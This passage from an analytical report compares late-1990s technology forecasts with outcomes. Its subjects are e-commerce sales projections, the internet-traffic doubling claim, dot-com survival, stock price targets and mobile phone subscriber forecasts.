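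The delay is shorter under Forrester's own definition, which included travel. Forrester estimated online sales of $174.5 billion in 2007 without travel, so the total with travel must have passed $184 billion by then. That makes the 1999 forecast at most three years late. The length of the delay therefore depends on the definition about as much as the size of the error does.

An error of three or seven years mattered to online shops, even though the change in how people shop was permanent. A company that had built warehouses for the sales forecast for 2004 needed customers in 2004, and few of the new online shops had enough cash to wait. Online sales rose from about 1% of American retail in 2000 to 2.5% in 2005, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, and reached 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce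 Sales* (2026).

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The most influential number of the boom was a claim about growth already under way, not strictly a forecast. In April 1998, the US Department of Commerce published *The Emerging Digital Economy*, which listed examples of rapid growth in its introduction. One was that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days", which is a 12.6-fold increase every year. The news agency AP reported it as something "the government said".

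The government had not measured the traffic itself. A later chapter credits the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest companies running internet backbones, the long-distance lines that carry data between cities. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the chapter's reference to a white paper by Inktomi, which sold software for easing the load on networks. Inktomi's source was Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. UUNET sold network capacity, so both companies stood to gain if customers believed traffic was about to overwhelm their networks.

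The government may have misinterpreted O'Dell's growth figure. Odlyzko found that in their statements from 1997 to 2001, O'Dell and UUNET's head, John Sidgmore, were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network. A company can double its capacity by buying more lines, whether or not anyone uses them. Newspapers, however, reported the figure as growth in traffic across the whole internet.

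People in the industry already had better information. In a November 1997 e-mail that Columbia University has kept online, Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, wrote that traffic on the backbone of the telephone company MCI was growing by 100% a year, down from 500% the year before. He added that others were reporting higher figures. According to a message quoted by Lee (2010), in *off-topic*, AT&T's internet business was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year while its research laboratory was measuring a doubling.

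### What Coffman and Odlyzko measured

The researchers at that laboratory were Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko. They had good records for the years through 1994, because most American internet traffic then crossed a single backbone, NSFNET, which the government paid for and monitored closely. The commercial networks that took over published little, so Coffman and Odlyzko pieced together estimates from whatever the companies and large institutions would release, and gave wide ranges to show their uncertainty.

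Coffman and Odlyzko's first results, in *The size and growth rate of the internet* (1998), show why people found it plausible that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, doubling roughly every 110 days. In 1997 growth fell back to about 100% a year, its rate in the early 1990s. The 100-day claim was therefore a fair description of 1995 and 1996, but the Commerce Department published it more than a year after that period ended.

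Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, extended the estimates to 2000. The table below compares their estimates with the traffic that would have resulted from doubling every 100 days from the end of 1997, starting from the middle of their range for that year. A terabyte is a million megabytes.

| December of | Measured (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days | Ratio | Log error |
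|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,250 | 1 | 0 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | about 41,000 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | about 510,000 | about 40 | 1.60 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 6.4 million | about 230 | 2.37 |

Anyone who relied on the claim about traffic growth for three years would have overestimated traffic by a factor of more than 200, a far larger error than in any of the retail forecasts. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out that simple arithmetic should have exposed the error. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 150 million American users would have been receiving about 5 million bits a second, day and night. In 1998, the modem in most homes could receive at most 28,800 bits a second.

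People kept repeating the claim that internet traffic was doubling every few months. Odlyzko noted in *Internet growth* that Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. In 2001 Larry Roberts, who had led the work on ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, and later co-founded a network equipment company, said that traffic was growing fourfold a year and would keep doing so through 2008. According to Caslon, an Australian consultancy, Cerf and Odlyzko both disagreed, and Cerf thought that growth of 80% to 100% a year was likely to continue.

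According to later University of Minnesota estimates listed in *Internet traffic*, American backbone traffic grew by about 60% a year from the end of 2001 to the end of 2008. At Roberts's rate, traffic would have reached about 600 times its actual level by 2008. Cerf's forecast was much closer but also too high.

Coffman and Odlyzko also forecast too much growth. They had proposed that data traffic naturally doubled every year, much as computer chips steadily improved, and saw "reasonable arguments" for this to last through the decade. Doubling every year would have produced 6.5 times as much traffic by the end of 2009 as the Minnesota researchers estimated there was. Coffman and Odlyzko allowed "doubling" to mean anything from 70% to 150% a year, but actual growth was below that range. Odlyzko (2017), in *The Growth Rate*, wrote that the growth rate had been falling for almost two decades.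 Coffman and Odlyzko avoided an enormous error because they had measured current growth correctly, but they could not tell from this how long the trend would last.

### How the claim helped to fill the ground with fibre

Digging the trench is a large part of the cost of laying optical fibre, the glass strands that carry data as pulses of light. A company that expects to need more fibre later therefore has good reason to lay it all at once. To a company expecting traffic to grow 2,000-fold in three years, almost any amount of fibre would look too small. Several companies reached this conclusion at about the same time and built competing networks along the same routes.

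Many also believed that users would fill any capacity a company could build. Coffman and Odlyzko tested this on JANET, the network that connects British universities. When JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998, it said in a press release that use of the new capacity had been "brisk" and that afternoon traffic had exceeded 80 million bits a second, out of a possible 90 million. But JANET's daily statistics showed that traffic had risen by less than a third. On weekdays, the link from America went from nearly 60% full to about a third full.

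Traffic was actually doubling every year, which justified laying much less new cable than companies did. Equipment makers were learning to send more colours of light down each fibre, which roughly doubled its capacity every year. A company could therefore have kept up with traffic largely by replacing the equipment at the ends of its existing cables.

Traffic was also a poor guide to revenue. At the end of 2000, American mobile phone calls amounted to about 1,500 terabytes a month, a small fraction of the traffic on the internet backbones. But mobile companies took in about $49 billion that year, while internet connections brought in less than $25 billion. A company could have predicted traffic correctly and still badly overestimated the revenue from carrying it.

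Coffman and Odlyzko think that telecom shares crashed in 2000 because investors realised that far more capacity had been built or was under construction than traffic could fill. Odlyzko put the cost of unneeded networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). How much of this overbuilding was due to the 100-day claim is hard to tell. Money was cheap and many companies each hoped for a large share of the market, so they would probably have built too much even if they had known the true growth rate. But they could cite the claim when anyone asked where the customers would come from.

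Much of the fibre laid in that period seems never to have carried data, because better fibre came on the market before anyone needed it. Some of the digging was still useful, because companies had often buried four ducts and put fibre in only one, and some later used the empty ducts for newer cables.

### Scores for adoption, market size and timing

The Commerce Department report that spread the traffic claim also had one of the best forecasts of the period. About 100 million people were using the internet in early 1998, and the department wrote that "some experts" believed a billion might be connected by 2005, which turned out to be roughly right. The wording was cautious, but a tenfold increase in seven years was hard to predict.

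In the table below, a sales forecast within 25% of the Census total counts as a near miss, and therefore as a partial hit.

| Kind of claim | Claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A billion internet users by 2005 (Department of Commerce) | Hit |
| Adoption | A fifth of Americans shopping remotely for groceries around 2005 (Leyden and Schwartz) | Miss |
| Adoption | Traffic growing fourfold a year through 2008 (Roberts) | Miss, about 600 times too high |
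| Market size | Online sales in 1998 and 2000 (Forrester and Jupiter, 1995 and 1997) | Four misses, 1.6 to 3.8 times too low |
| Market size | $184 billion in 2004 and $269 billion in 2005 (Forrester) | Two misses, 2.6 and 3.0 times too high |
| Market size | $104 billion in 2005 (Jupiter, 2001) | Partial hit, 17% too high |
| Timing | Online sales to pass $184 billion by 2004 (Forrester) | Miss, three to seven years late |
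| Timing | Online sales to pass $104 billion by 2005 (Jupiter, 2001) | Partial hit, one year late |

The timing scores are not additional evidence because they come from the same forecasts as the market-size scores. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days is not in the table because the Commerce Department stated it in the past tense and didn't say when the doubling would end. The people building networks treated it as a forecast.

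## The dot-com years: forecasts of company survival, share prices and productivity

By February 2000 investors were already giving up on eToys, Toby Lenk's online toy shop. Goldfarb and Kirsch date its $86 share price and $7.7 billion value to that month, but reports from the time put the peak in 1999. According to InternetNews' *Adieu, eToys*, the shares reached $86 on 11 October 1999 and ended the year at $26.25. By late January 2000 the company was worth about $2 billion. The stock market had valued eToys above Toys "R" Us, at $7.8 billion to $5.6 billion, on eToys' first day of trading in May 1999, according to the company history *eToys Inc*.

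eToys lost some 70% of its value before the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, so the general crash can't explain most of its fall. Investors were worried about its costs. InternetNews' *eToys Fails To Impress Investors* reports that the shares dropped 23% in a morning, to about $16, after the company announced that its holiday sales had more than quadrupled to $106.8 million. It had lost $75.5 million in the same quarter. InternetNews thought scepticism had probably driven the shares "as low as they'll go", but they later fell to nine cents.

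Lenk wrote to shareholders that March, "We believe our largest quarterly loss is behind us." ABC News' *The Rise and Fall of eToys* treats this as plainly wrong, but whether it was depends on which accounting charges are counted. CNNMoney (2015) gives a loss of $74.5 million for the last quarter of 2000, just under the $75.5 million of a year earlier. Without certain charges, the earlier loss was $62.5 million, so if the later figure also excludes them, the loss grew.

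In May 2000 eToys forecast that its gross profit would soon cover the cost of packing orders, serving customers and processing card payments. Olavsrud (2000) reported this in *eToys Plans New Product Categories, Anticipates Profit*, a headline that overstated the forecast. The forecast excluded advertising, on which eToys had spent $56 million to sell $151 million of goods. The company had expected to make an overall profit by the year ending in March 2003, but it withdrew that forecast in December 2000, according to InternetNews' *eToys Hitting Bottom*. Three months later it filed for bankruptcy and declared its shares worthless.

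Toys "R" Us collapsed in 2018, 17 years after eToys. Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute its collapse to Walmart and Amazon rather than to specialist toy sites. Lenk was right that a chain of toy shops was vulnerable, but wrong about when it would fail and who would take its customers.

### Share prices

An analyst's price target is a forecast of a share's price, usually within a year. Strategists at the big banks make similar forecasts for an index, such as the S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies, or the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers 30. Companies sometimes split each share into several cheaper ones, so the table gives Qualcomm prices in terms of the shares that existed when the analyst made the forecast.

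| Made | Forecast | Actual figure at that date | Forecast ratio | Level first reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | Amazon at $400 (Henry Blodget) | No date given | – | January 1999 |
| 1999 | Dow at 36,000 by 2002–2004 (James Glassman and Kevin Hassett) | Below 11,000 | At least 3.3 | November 2021 |
| 1999 | Dow at 40,000 by 2016 (a rival book) | About 19,800 | 2.0 | May 2024 |
| 1999 | Dow at 100,000 by 2020 (another rival) | About 30,600 | 3.3 | Not by early 2026 |
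| December 1999 | Qualcomm at $1,000 within a year (Walter Piecyk) | About $330 | 3.0 | Late 2020 |
| December 1999 | S&P 500 up 8–10% in 2000 (Abby Joseph Cohen) | Down 10% | 1.2 | 2013 |
| January 2001 | S&P 500 at 1,582 at the end of 2001 (average of a Reuters poll) | 1,148 | 1.4 | 2013 |
| December 2001 | S&P 500 at about 1,325 at the end of 2002 (median of ten strategists) | 880 | 1.5 | 2006 |

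Seven of the eight were too high, and Blodget's had no date. This can't serve as a base rate, since people remember several of these forecasts because of how they turned out. The S&P 500 forecasts are better evidence. CNN/Money listed the 2002 targets of ten strategists, who worked for most of the big Wall Street firms. *Targeting stocks in 2002* (Zunitch, 2001) noted their wide range, from a 36% rise to a 17% fall. All ten were too high. Doug Cliggott of J.P. Morgan, the only strategist to expect a fall, missed by 8%.

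A forecast of no change would have beaten the other nine. It would also have beaten the Reuters poll for 2001 that Fox News reported in *Wall St Analysts See Good '02 for Stocks* (2001), and the forecast for 2000 by Cohen of Goldman Sachs that CNNfn reported in *Cohen keeps 2000 targets* (1999). This comparison is a little harsh, because share prices rise in most years and had not fallen three years running since 1939–41. But investors most need help before a fall, and a strategist who predicts a rise every December never warns them of one.

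Blodget's $400 target for Amazon was the only one of these forecasts that appeared to succeed, and it did so partly by pushing up the share price. The shares jumped 19% on the day he published it (CNNfn, *Amazon soars on $400 target*, 1998) and passed $400 within three weeks (Elfenbein, *Amazon Breaks $1,600*, 2013). His underlying business forecast is a fairer test. Blodget wrote that Amazon could reach $10 billion in revenue and $10 in earnings per share within five years. In 2003 Amazon had revenue of $5.3 billion and earned about 50 cents per 1998 share, adjusted for later stock splits. His revenue forecast was 1.9 times the actual figure, and his earnings forecast was about 20 times the actual figure. Amazon reached the forecast revenue in 2006 and the forecast earnings in 2009.

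Piecyk, an analyst at PaineWebber, had a similar problem with Qualcomm, which owned patents on a way for many mobile phones to share the same frequencies. He called this method "the technology of choice for the next decade", according to CNNfn's *Techs up, led by Qualcomm* (1999), and expected as much as $20 billion in royalties. The shares rose 31% that day. He was largely right about the technology, which became the basis of most third-generation networks. But the shares took more than 20 years to reach his target price, which CBS News (1999) reported he expected within 12 months.

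### The argument for a Dow of 36,000

Glassman, a newspaper columnist, and Hassett, an economist, published *Dow 36,000* in September 1999, when the Dow stood a little above 10,000. Unlike most of the boom's forecasters, they had a theory to support their forecast. Investors have usually demanded a higher return from shares than from government bonds because share prices fluctuate. Glassman and Hassett argued that shares were no riskier than bonds for anyone who held them long enough, and that once investors understood this, they would accept a lower return and pay more for shares, until prices reached a level the book called "perfectly reasonable". According to *Dow Infinity*, the Washington Examiner's review of the book, that level was more than three times the level of prices at the time.

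A simple formula shows how a small change in investors' attitudes could do so much:

share price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − growth rate of dividends)

Suppose a share will pay a $2 dividend next year and its dividends will grow by 4% a year. If investors require a return of 8%, the share is worth $2 divided by the difference between 8% and 4%, or $50. If they come to accept 5.33%, it is worth about $150. This sensitivity makes the formula unreliable for forecasting share prices, since nobody can predict to within a percentage point what return investors will require in five years.

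Investors continued to demand the higher return. In an interview in *Remember ‘Dow 36,000’?* (Regan, 2021), Glassman said that the book's mistake was to define risk only as the volatility of share prices, and that events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 had taught him more about risk. He also regretted suggesting that the rise would come soon, and recalled the economist Allan Meltzer's advice: "Never associate a date with a number."

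The Dow first closed above 36,000 on 2 November 2021, about 17 years after the latest date Glassman and Hassett had expected. Shortly before, the economist Kenneth Rogoff (2021) had defended them in *Why the Dow 36000 Forecast Was Right*. He pointed to a 1998 article in which they argued, with many qualifications, that the Dow could reach 35,000 in the long run. That is a reasonable defence of the article, but not of their book, which, according to C-SPAN, the publisher sold with the promise that the Dow "will soon reach 36,000".

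The Dow's eventual rise to 36,000 does not support the theory either. The theory predicted a single large jump, equivalent to growth of between 28% and 50% a year. The Dow grew by a little under 6% a year over the 22 years, an ordinary rate that can be explained without any change in how investors see risk. Consumer prices rose by about 65% in that time, so matching the book's 36,000 in real terms would have taken a Dow of nearly 60,000. It had reached only 50,000 by February 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Ghost of Dow 36,000* (2026).

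Left Business Observer noticed that of three books on sale in 1999 with forecasts for the Dow, the one with the smallest number was the most fanciful. The forecasts of 40,000 by 2016 and 100,000 by 2020 required growth of only about 8% and 11% a year, but both were still at least double the level the Dow reached.

### How many dot-coms survived

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) found in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* that about half of the dot-coms failed. People who guess the share usually say about 90%, according to an article on CIO Index.

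The researchers used the files of one venture capital fund in the American Northeast. During the boom and its aftermath, 1,142 groups had asked the fund for money, and 1,003 of them planned to earn revenue through the internet. The researchers dropped 205 that had never launched a website with something to buy and ten with incomplete records, which left 788 firms. They then checked current and archived websites to see whether each firm, or a company that had bought it, was still offering the same service in 2004. By this test, 376 firms, or 48%, had survived.

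The definition of survival is generous in places, since it includes 57 firms that had been acquired, perhaps cheaply and in distress. Counting those as failures lowers the survival rate to 40%, and also counting the 205 that never launched lowers it to 32%. Even 32% is about three times what most people guess. Other choices understated survival, such as counting a firm as dead if its website still worked but nobody had updated it for years. The fund's applicants also seem to have been slightly weaker than internet start-ups in general.

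On average, 14% of the dot-com firms closed each year, which was not unusually high for a young industry. American carmakers closed at a rate of 15% a year between 1900 and 1909, as did television makers in the early 1950s, and 30% of tyre makers closed in 1921 alone.

The popular belief probably comes from the companies that people had heard of. Only 14% of the firms in the study ever received venture capital, and far fewer sold shares to the public. The typical survivor was obscure, and only 61 of the 376 had a website among the 100,000 most visited.

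Investors did much worse than the firms. The researchers looked separately at the 138 firms that had raised at least $3 million each, for a total of $2.92 billion. Half had closed, 17 had been sold or had gone public, and 52 were still private. The researchers estimated that the investments that had ended returned −44.5% a year, even with generous guesses about undisclosed sale prices. If all 52 remaining firms later did as well as the 17, the return on the whole group would rise to 11.1% a year, still poor for such a risky investment. Raising more money did not clearly help a firm survive. The claim that "nearly all failed" is therefore false for the companies, but much closer to the truth for investors in the larger ones.

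Goldfarb and colleagues went further and suggested that the boom had produced too few dot-coms. In their account, founders believed that only a company that grew very fast could win, so they stayed out of any market where a well-funded rival had already started. This is possible, but the researchers admit that the high survival rate is their only direct evidence for it. The low cost of running a small website could explain that rate equally well.

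### Forrester's forecast of a collapse

In April 2000 Forrester predicted that weak finances, competition and nervous investors would drive most online-only retailers out of business "by 2001". At about the same time, it forecast $269 billion of online sales for 2005. The two forecasts are compatible, since a market can grow quickly while most of its early sellers fail.

Nobody seems to have counted how many online-only retailers closed, so the survival study is the nearest test. No more than 15% of its firms closed each year in 2000 and 2001, for a total of at most 28% by the end of 2001. Retailers were a minority of the sample and may have done worse than the rest, but for most of them to have closed by then, they would have had to fail at about twice the average rate. If "by 2001" meant before the year began, the rate would have had to be more than three times the average. The forecast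 was probably wrong.

Forrester also said which shops would go first:

- Sellers of books, software and flowers would merge or close by the autumn of 2000. Amazon, the biggest bookseller online, did neither.
- Sellers of pet supplies, toys and electronics would collapse before the next holiday season. Pets.com closed that November, and eToys lasted until March. This is a partial hit.
- Sellers of clothes and furniture would remain stable until 2002. The clothes shop Boo.com failed in May 2000 and the furniture shop Living.com in August. This is a miss.

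Its forecast of the winners was better. It expected established shops and mail-order companies to recover because they already had customers, warehouses and suppliers. Many did, and Walmart became one of the largest online retailers in America, although well behind Amazon. The broad warning was useful to investors in April 2000, even though the number and the timing were wrong.

### Productivity and the end of shops

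Supporters of the "new economy" believed that information technology had permanently raised the rate at which the economy could grow. The *Washington Examiner* review described a revolution in information technology "whose benefits are only now beginning to be felt". The usual measure of such benefits is labour productivity, or output per hour of work. In the United States it grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then slowed to about 1.5% a year until 2019.

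Nine years of faster productivity growth left output per hour about 13% higher than it would have been at the old rate. Economists disagreed about the cause. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve calculated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University replied that most of it came from the factories that made computers and other durable goods, and that the rest was a temporary effect of the booming economy. In 2001 the consultancy McKinsey traced nearly all of the acceleration to six industries, including retailing and wholesaling, where it credited much of the gain to Walmart's large stores and efficient management and to the rivals who copied them.

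Gordon's point about the booming economy looks weaker in hindsight, because productivity kept growing quickly after the crash, when companies were cutting their spending on computers. But John Fernald, another Federal Reserve economist, found that growth slowed after 2004, before the financial crisis, and mainly in the industries that made information technology or relied on it heavily. This suggests that the technology raised productivity growth for about a decade and then stopped adding to it. The optimists were right that productivity would grow faster, but wrong that the faster growth would continue.

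Lenk and others also expected the internet to put physical shops out of business. They were wrong about this too, as only 17.1% of American retail sales were online in 2026. Better-run physical shops even contributed to the productivity boom.

### Right about the internet and still losing money

Suppose an investor read Blodget's report, decided that Amazon would dominate online shopping, and bought shares when they reached $400 in January 1999. Amazon later split each share into six, so the purchase price was equivalent to $66.67. According to Elfenbein, the shares were at $6 shortly after September 2001. By then the investor had lost 91% of the money, even though the forecast about the company was correct.

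Investors who held on to their Amazon shares did recover their money. Elfenbein (2009), in *Blodget Vindicated!*, notes that the shares had reached $138 by December 2009. After adjusting for stock splits, that is a gain of about 7% a year on a purchase at $400. This was a decent return, but a modest one for picking the most successful online shop in the world. An investor who had borrowed to buy the shares, or who needed the money in 2001, would have done worse. Elfenbein admits he would not have had the nerve to hold on.

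Buying the whole sector was no safer for late buyers. Someone who bought the Nasdaq index at its peak in March 2000 did not recover the money, after inflation, until January 2018, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. They also cite an index of 400 dot-com shares that rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000 and then lost 80% in nine months. Even after that crash, anyone who had held those shares since the end of 1997 would have doubled their money.

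Goldfarb and colleagues quote an estimate that each dollar of venture capital put into dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all the gain came from a handful of companies that investors had backed by 1997.

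## Mobile phones and the mobile internet: forecasts and results

For almost 20 years, people in the mobile phone industry forecast too few customers. Time's *Why So Many Are Going Beep!*, written shortly before the first commercial American cellular network opened in Chicago in 1983, reported that the trade association Telocator expected as many as 3 million mobile phones in the country by 1990, up from just 180,000 at the time, all on older systems. The actual number in 1990 was 5.3 million.

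Other forecasters missed by more. In *Mobile phones*, published in *Fortune* in August 1984, Leinster forecast nearly a million subscribers by 1990. Earlier that year, Donald Porter, marketing director of the phone company Telephone and Data Systems, forecast more than 2 million by the end of the century, which seemed boastful at the time, according to RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS* (2008). The table also includes forecasts by the phone company GTE from the early 1990s (reported by Tech Monitor), the consultancy EMCI (RCR Wireless News, *60 MILLION PLUS PEOPLE WILL SUBSCRIBE TO CELLULAR BY 2000, EMCI PREDICTS*) and the bank Lehman Brothers (Gregson, *LEHMAN BROTHERS REVISES WIRELESS GROWTH ESTIMATES FOR THE POSITIVE*). Most of the actual figures are year-end counts by the industry's trade association, CTIA.

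| Made | Forecaster | Forecast for the United States | Actual figure | Forecast ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | AT&T (disputed) | 900,000 subscribers in 2000 | 109 million | 0.008 | −2.08 |
| 1983 | Telocator | Up to 3 million phones in 1990 | 5.3 million | 0.57 | −0.25 |
| 1984 | *Fortune* | Nearly 1 million in 1990 | 5.3 million | 0.19 | −0.72 |
| 1984 | Donald Porter | Over 2 million in 2000 | 109 million | 0.02 | −1.74 |
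| Early 1990s | GTE | About 40 million in 2000 | 109 million | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| 1993 | Industry analysts | 25 million in 1997 | About 50 million | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 1995 | EMCI | 80 million in 2000 | 109 million | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| 1999 | Lehman Brothers | 50% of people by 2002 | 49% | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| 1999 | Lehman Brothers | 70% of people by 2007 | 85% | 0.82 | −0.08 |

*Fortune* deserves a little leniency, because it expected nearly a million subscribers even if prices stayed at their introductory level, which it thought unlikely. Its figure was therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess. Porter's forecast of "over 2 million" is literally true, since the actual number was 109 million, but he can't have meant a number that large. Motorola's 1980 forecast of 207,399 phones in ten markets was too precise for a product that nobody could yet buy, and it gets no score because the later counts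 are national.

According to a 1999 article reprinted in *#TBT* (Hill, 2020), when the mobile phone industry turned ten in 1993, observers joked about how wrong the early forecasts had been while publishing new ones that were also far too low. These observers included the analysts who expected 25 million subscribers by 1997.

*Time*'s revenue forecast for 1990 was much more accurate than the forecast of the number of phones on which it was based. *Time* expected as much as $5.4 billion a year, and the networks took in about $4.5 billion. They had almost twice as many customers as Telocator's upper figure, but each customer spent much less than expected. (The $5.4 billion figure works out only with a monthly bill of $150, although the article gives an average of $125.) *Fortune* expected calls to bring in $4 billion a year by about 1994. Actual revenue was about $14 billion, 3.6 times the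 forecast.

### Who forecast 900,000 subscribers?

The most famous forecast in the table is also the hardest to trace. Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors, attributed it to AT&T's Bell Labs in the mid-1990s. Accounts of the career of Craig McCaw, who built the largest American cellular company, refer to an AT&T document he came across in 1981. Other sources trace the figure to a filing that the Bell System (AT&T and its local telephone companies) made with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator.

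The most popular version of the story attributes the forecast to McKinsey. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, AT&T hired the consultancy in 1980, and McKinsey projected 900,000 American subscribers by 2000 and advised that the technology was not worth pursuing. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024) gives the same 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world, as *The Economist* did in 1999. The world had about 740 million mobile subscribers at the end of 2000, so the worldwide version makes the forecast about 800 times too low, compared with about 120 times for the American version.

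None of these accounts reproduces the original document. The evidence best supports AT&T as the source, because the earliest account names Bell Labs, AT&T's laboratory, and McCaw could more easily have found an AT&T filing than a consultant's private advice. Bell Labs could have produced the figure for a filing, so both attributions may be right. McKinsey may have contributed too, but the sources that name it are late and differ on whether the forecast covered America or the world.

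The figure of 900,000 subscribers by 2000 also doesn't fit what AT&T was saying a little later. If the company ever believed that figure, it had apparently changed its mind by 1983, when Time reported that AT&T alone expected to sign up 1.5 million customers in 35 cities by 1990. Two years earlier, FCC commissioner Joseph Fogarty had written in a statement included in *Comments on Cellular Radio* (1981) that AT&T's market tests in Illinois showed "substantially greater" demand than expected.

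In 1983, AT&T was running the Chicago trial and had licences for six other cities. It gave up its cellular business when the government broke up the company at the start of 1984, and the business went to the new regional phone companies. This casts doubt on the usual story that a bad forecast made AT&T abandon mobile phones, though low expectations could still have made the business easier to give up. Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that AT&T had not seen a ready market for its own invention, and RCR Wireless News makes a similar point.

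McCaw saw the same figure as a reason to buy. The FCC allowed two networks in each area, and investors priced the licences per local resident. In the early 1980s, McCaw could buy them for about $4.50 per resident, so one licence for every part of the country would have cost about $1 billion. If those licences had attracted half of the 900,000 subscribers AT&T forecast, they would have cost about $2,300 per customer, or 15 months of bills at the $150 a month that Time expected. McCaw would also have had to build the networks and wait years for customers, so a profit wasn't guaranteed, but the licences could look reasonably priced even to someone who believed AT&T's terrible forecast.

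McCaw used AT&T's projection to help persuade lenders that the licences had value, and borrowed against them to buy more. *McCaw's mark* (Gregson, 2001) puts the price of licences by 1989 at $250 per resident. McCaw's company owed about $5.2 billion after buying a rival, LIN Broadcasting, and had still not made a profit when AT&T agreed to buy it. AT&T paid around $12 billion in 1994 to get back into the business. John Chapple, who had run McCaw's operations, described the staff's faith in wireless as almost religious, but said "even our expectations were conservative".

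### The ITU compares forecasts with results

In March 1996 Tim Kelly of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, told a conference of forecasters that their profession had been wrong about mobile phones for a decade. *Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996) lists forecasts that the trade press published in 1991 and 1992 alongside the results up to that point. Kelly then listed five new forecasts for 2000, including the ITU's own, and asked whether they would be more accurate.

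The table below adds the results for 2000. GSM is the digital standard that European countries had agreed to share. The European Union alone had well over 200 million mobile subscribers at the end of 2000, so the ratios for Europe are upper limits.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Actual figure | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | BIS Strategic Decisions | 1.9 million GSM users in Europe in 1995 | More than 7 million by mid-1995 | Below 0.27 |
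| 1991–92 | EMCI | 11.5 million in Europe in 2000 | More than 200 million | Below 0.06 |
| 1991–92 | ETCO | 16 million in Europe in 2000 | More than 200 million | Below 0.08 |
| 1991–92 | PA Consulting | 20 million in Europe in 2000 | More than 200 million | Below 0.10 |
| 1991–92 | Motorola | 100 million worldwide in 2000 | About 740 million | 0.14 |
| 1995 | Motorola | 200 million worldwide in 2000 | About 740 million | 0.27 |
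| 1995 | EMCI | 246 million worldwide in 2000 | About 740 million | 0.33 |
| 1995 | ITU | 260 million worldwide in 2000 | About 740 million | 0.35 |
| 1995 | AT&T | 300 million worldwide in 2000 | About 740 million | 0.41 |
| 1995 | Ericsson | 350 million worldwide in 2000 | About 740 million | 0.47 |

The 1995 forecasts are better evidence than the older ones because Kelly listed them before anyone knew the result. He chose the older ones for a table called "Getting it wrong" after he could see how they were turning out. All five 1995 forecasts were too low, by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, with an average log error of −0.44. EMCI's error is slightly more excusable because its figure left out a newer type of digital network.

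Ericsson's forecast, the highest of the five, required growth of 36% a year, but the actual rate was more than 50%. Ericsson and Motorola sold phones and network equipment, so they had good reason to promote the market, yet their forecasts were still too low. Kelly thought some caution was understandable. Low forecasts made it easy for operators to meet their business plans, but also left companies short of handsets and network capacity.

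### Which assumptions failed

Most early forecasters assumed that mobile phones would remain tools for business people. According to the 1999 article reprinted by Hill, many started by assuming that 1% or 2% of Americans would subscribe. In 1989 the European industry expected 5% of people to have a cellular phone in the long term. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst quoted by The Journal, recalled that in the 1990s it still seemed logical to expect 10% to 15% of people to have one, namely travelling salespeople and others with similar jobs.

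Experience with the old car telephones supported this view. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* describes their image as a crowded but "elite" service, generally unavailable to the public. New York Telephone had only 700 mobile phones in the whole city, and the wait for one was ten years. The waiting list proved a better guide to demand than the small number of users. In Los Angeles, about 15,000 people signed up in the first six months, nearly twice the initial estimate.

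Even people who expected fast growth found it hard to predict how fast. When the FCC asked the industry in 1984 why it needed more radio frequencies, only 14 mobile phone systems were operating. One executive compared the question to asking what size of tuxedo a baby would need as an adult, according to the Wireless History Foundation.

Handsets became much cheaper and smaller, as forecasters had mostly expected. In 1983 a car phone cost $1,500 to $2,500 and a portable one $3,500 to $4,500. The FCC had predicted in 1981 that prices would fall, and in 1984 the head of the electronics chain Tandy hoped to sell a car phone for about $1,000 within two years. Martin Cooper, who had developed Motorola's portable phone, thought portables might reach $1,000 within five years. Sims (1990), in *Cellular phones just gadgets or the latest necessity*, reported that the price of a car phone had fallen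 from about $2,000 to $400 in six years. By the mid-1990s the cheapest portables cost less than $100, and operators gave many away to customers who signed a contract. The weight of a typical phone fell by more than half between 1992 and 1994. The forecasters' bigger mistake was to underestimate how many people would want a phone at these prices. Sims already found elderly people, housewives and hikers among the users.

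Calls also became cheaper, though at first competition contributed little to this. American operators received $197 a month from the typical subscriber in 1985 and about $70 a decade later, according to Sheth and Sisodia. Channel Futures' *Is Wireless Service Telecom's New 'Air' Apparent?* also reports that the average bill fell every year from 1988. But some of this decline came from new customers who made fewer calls. Operators had begun to offer them plans with a monthly fee of $10 to $15 and a high price per minute. In July 1993 congressional investigators found that in at least two-thirds of areas, the two local operators charged almost the same prices. The United States nevertheless had more than 13 million subscribers by then, so growth did not depend on a price war.

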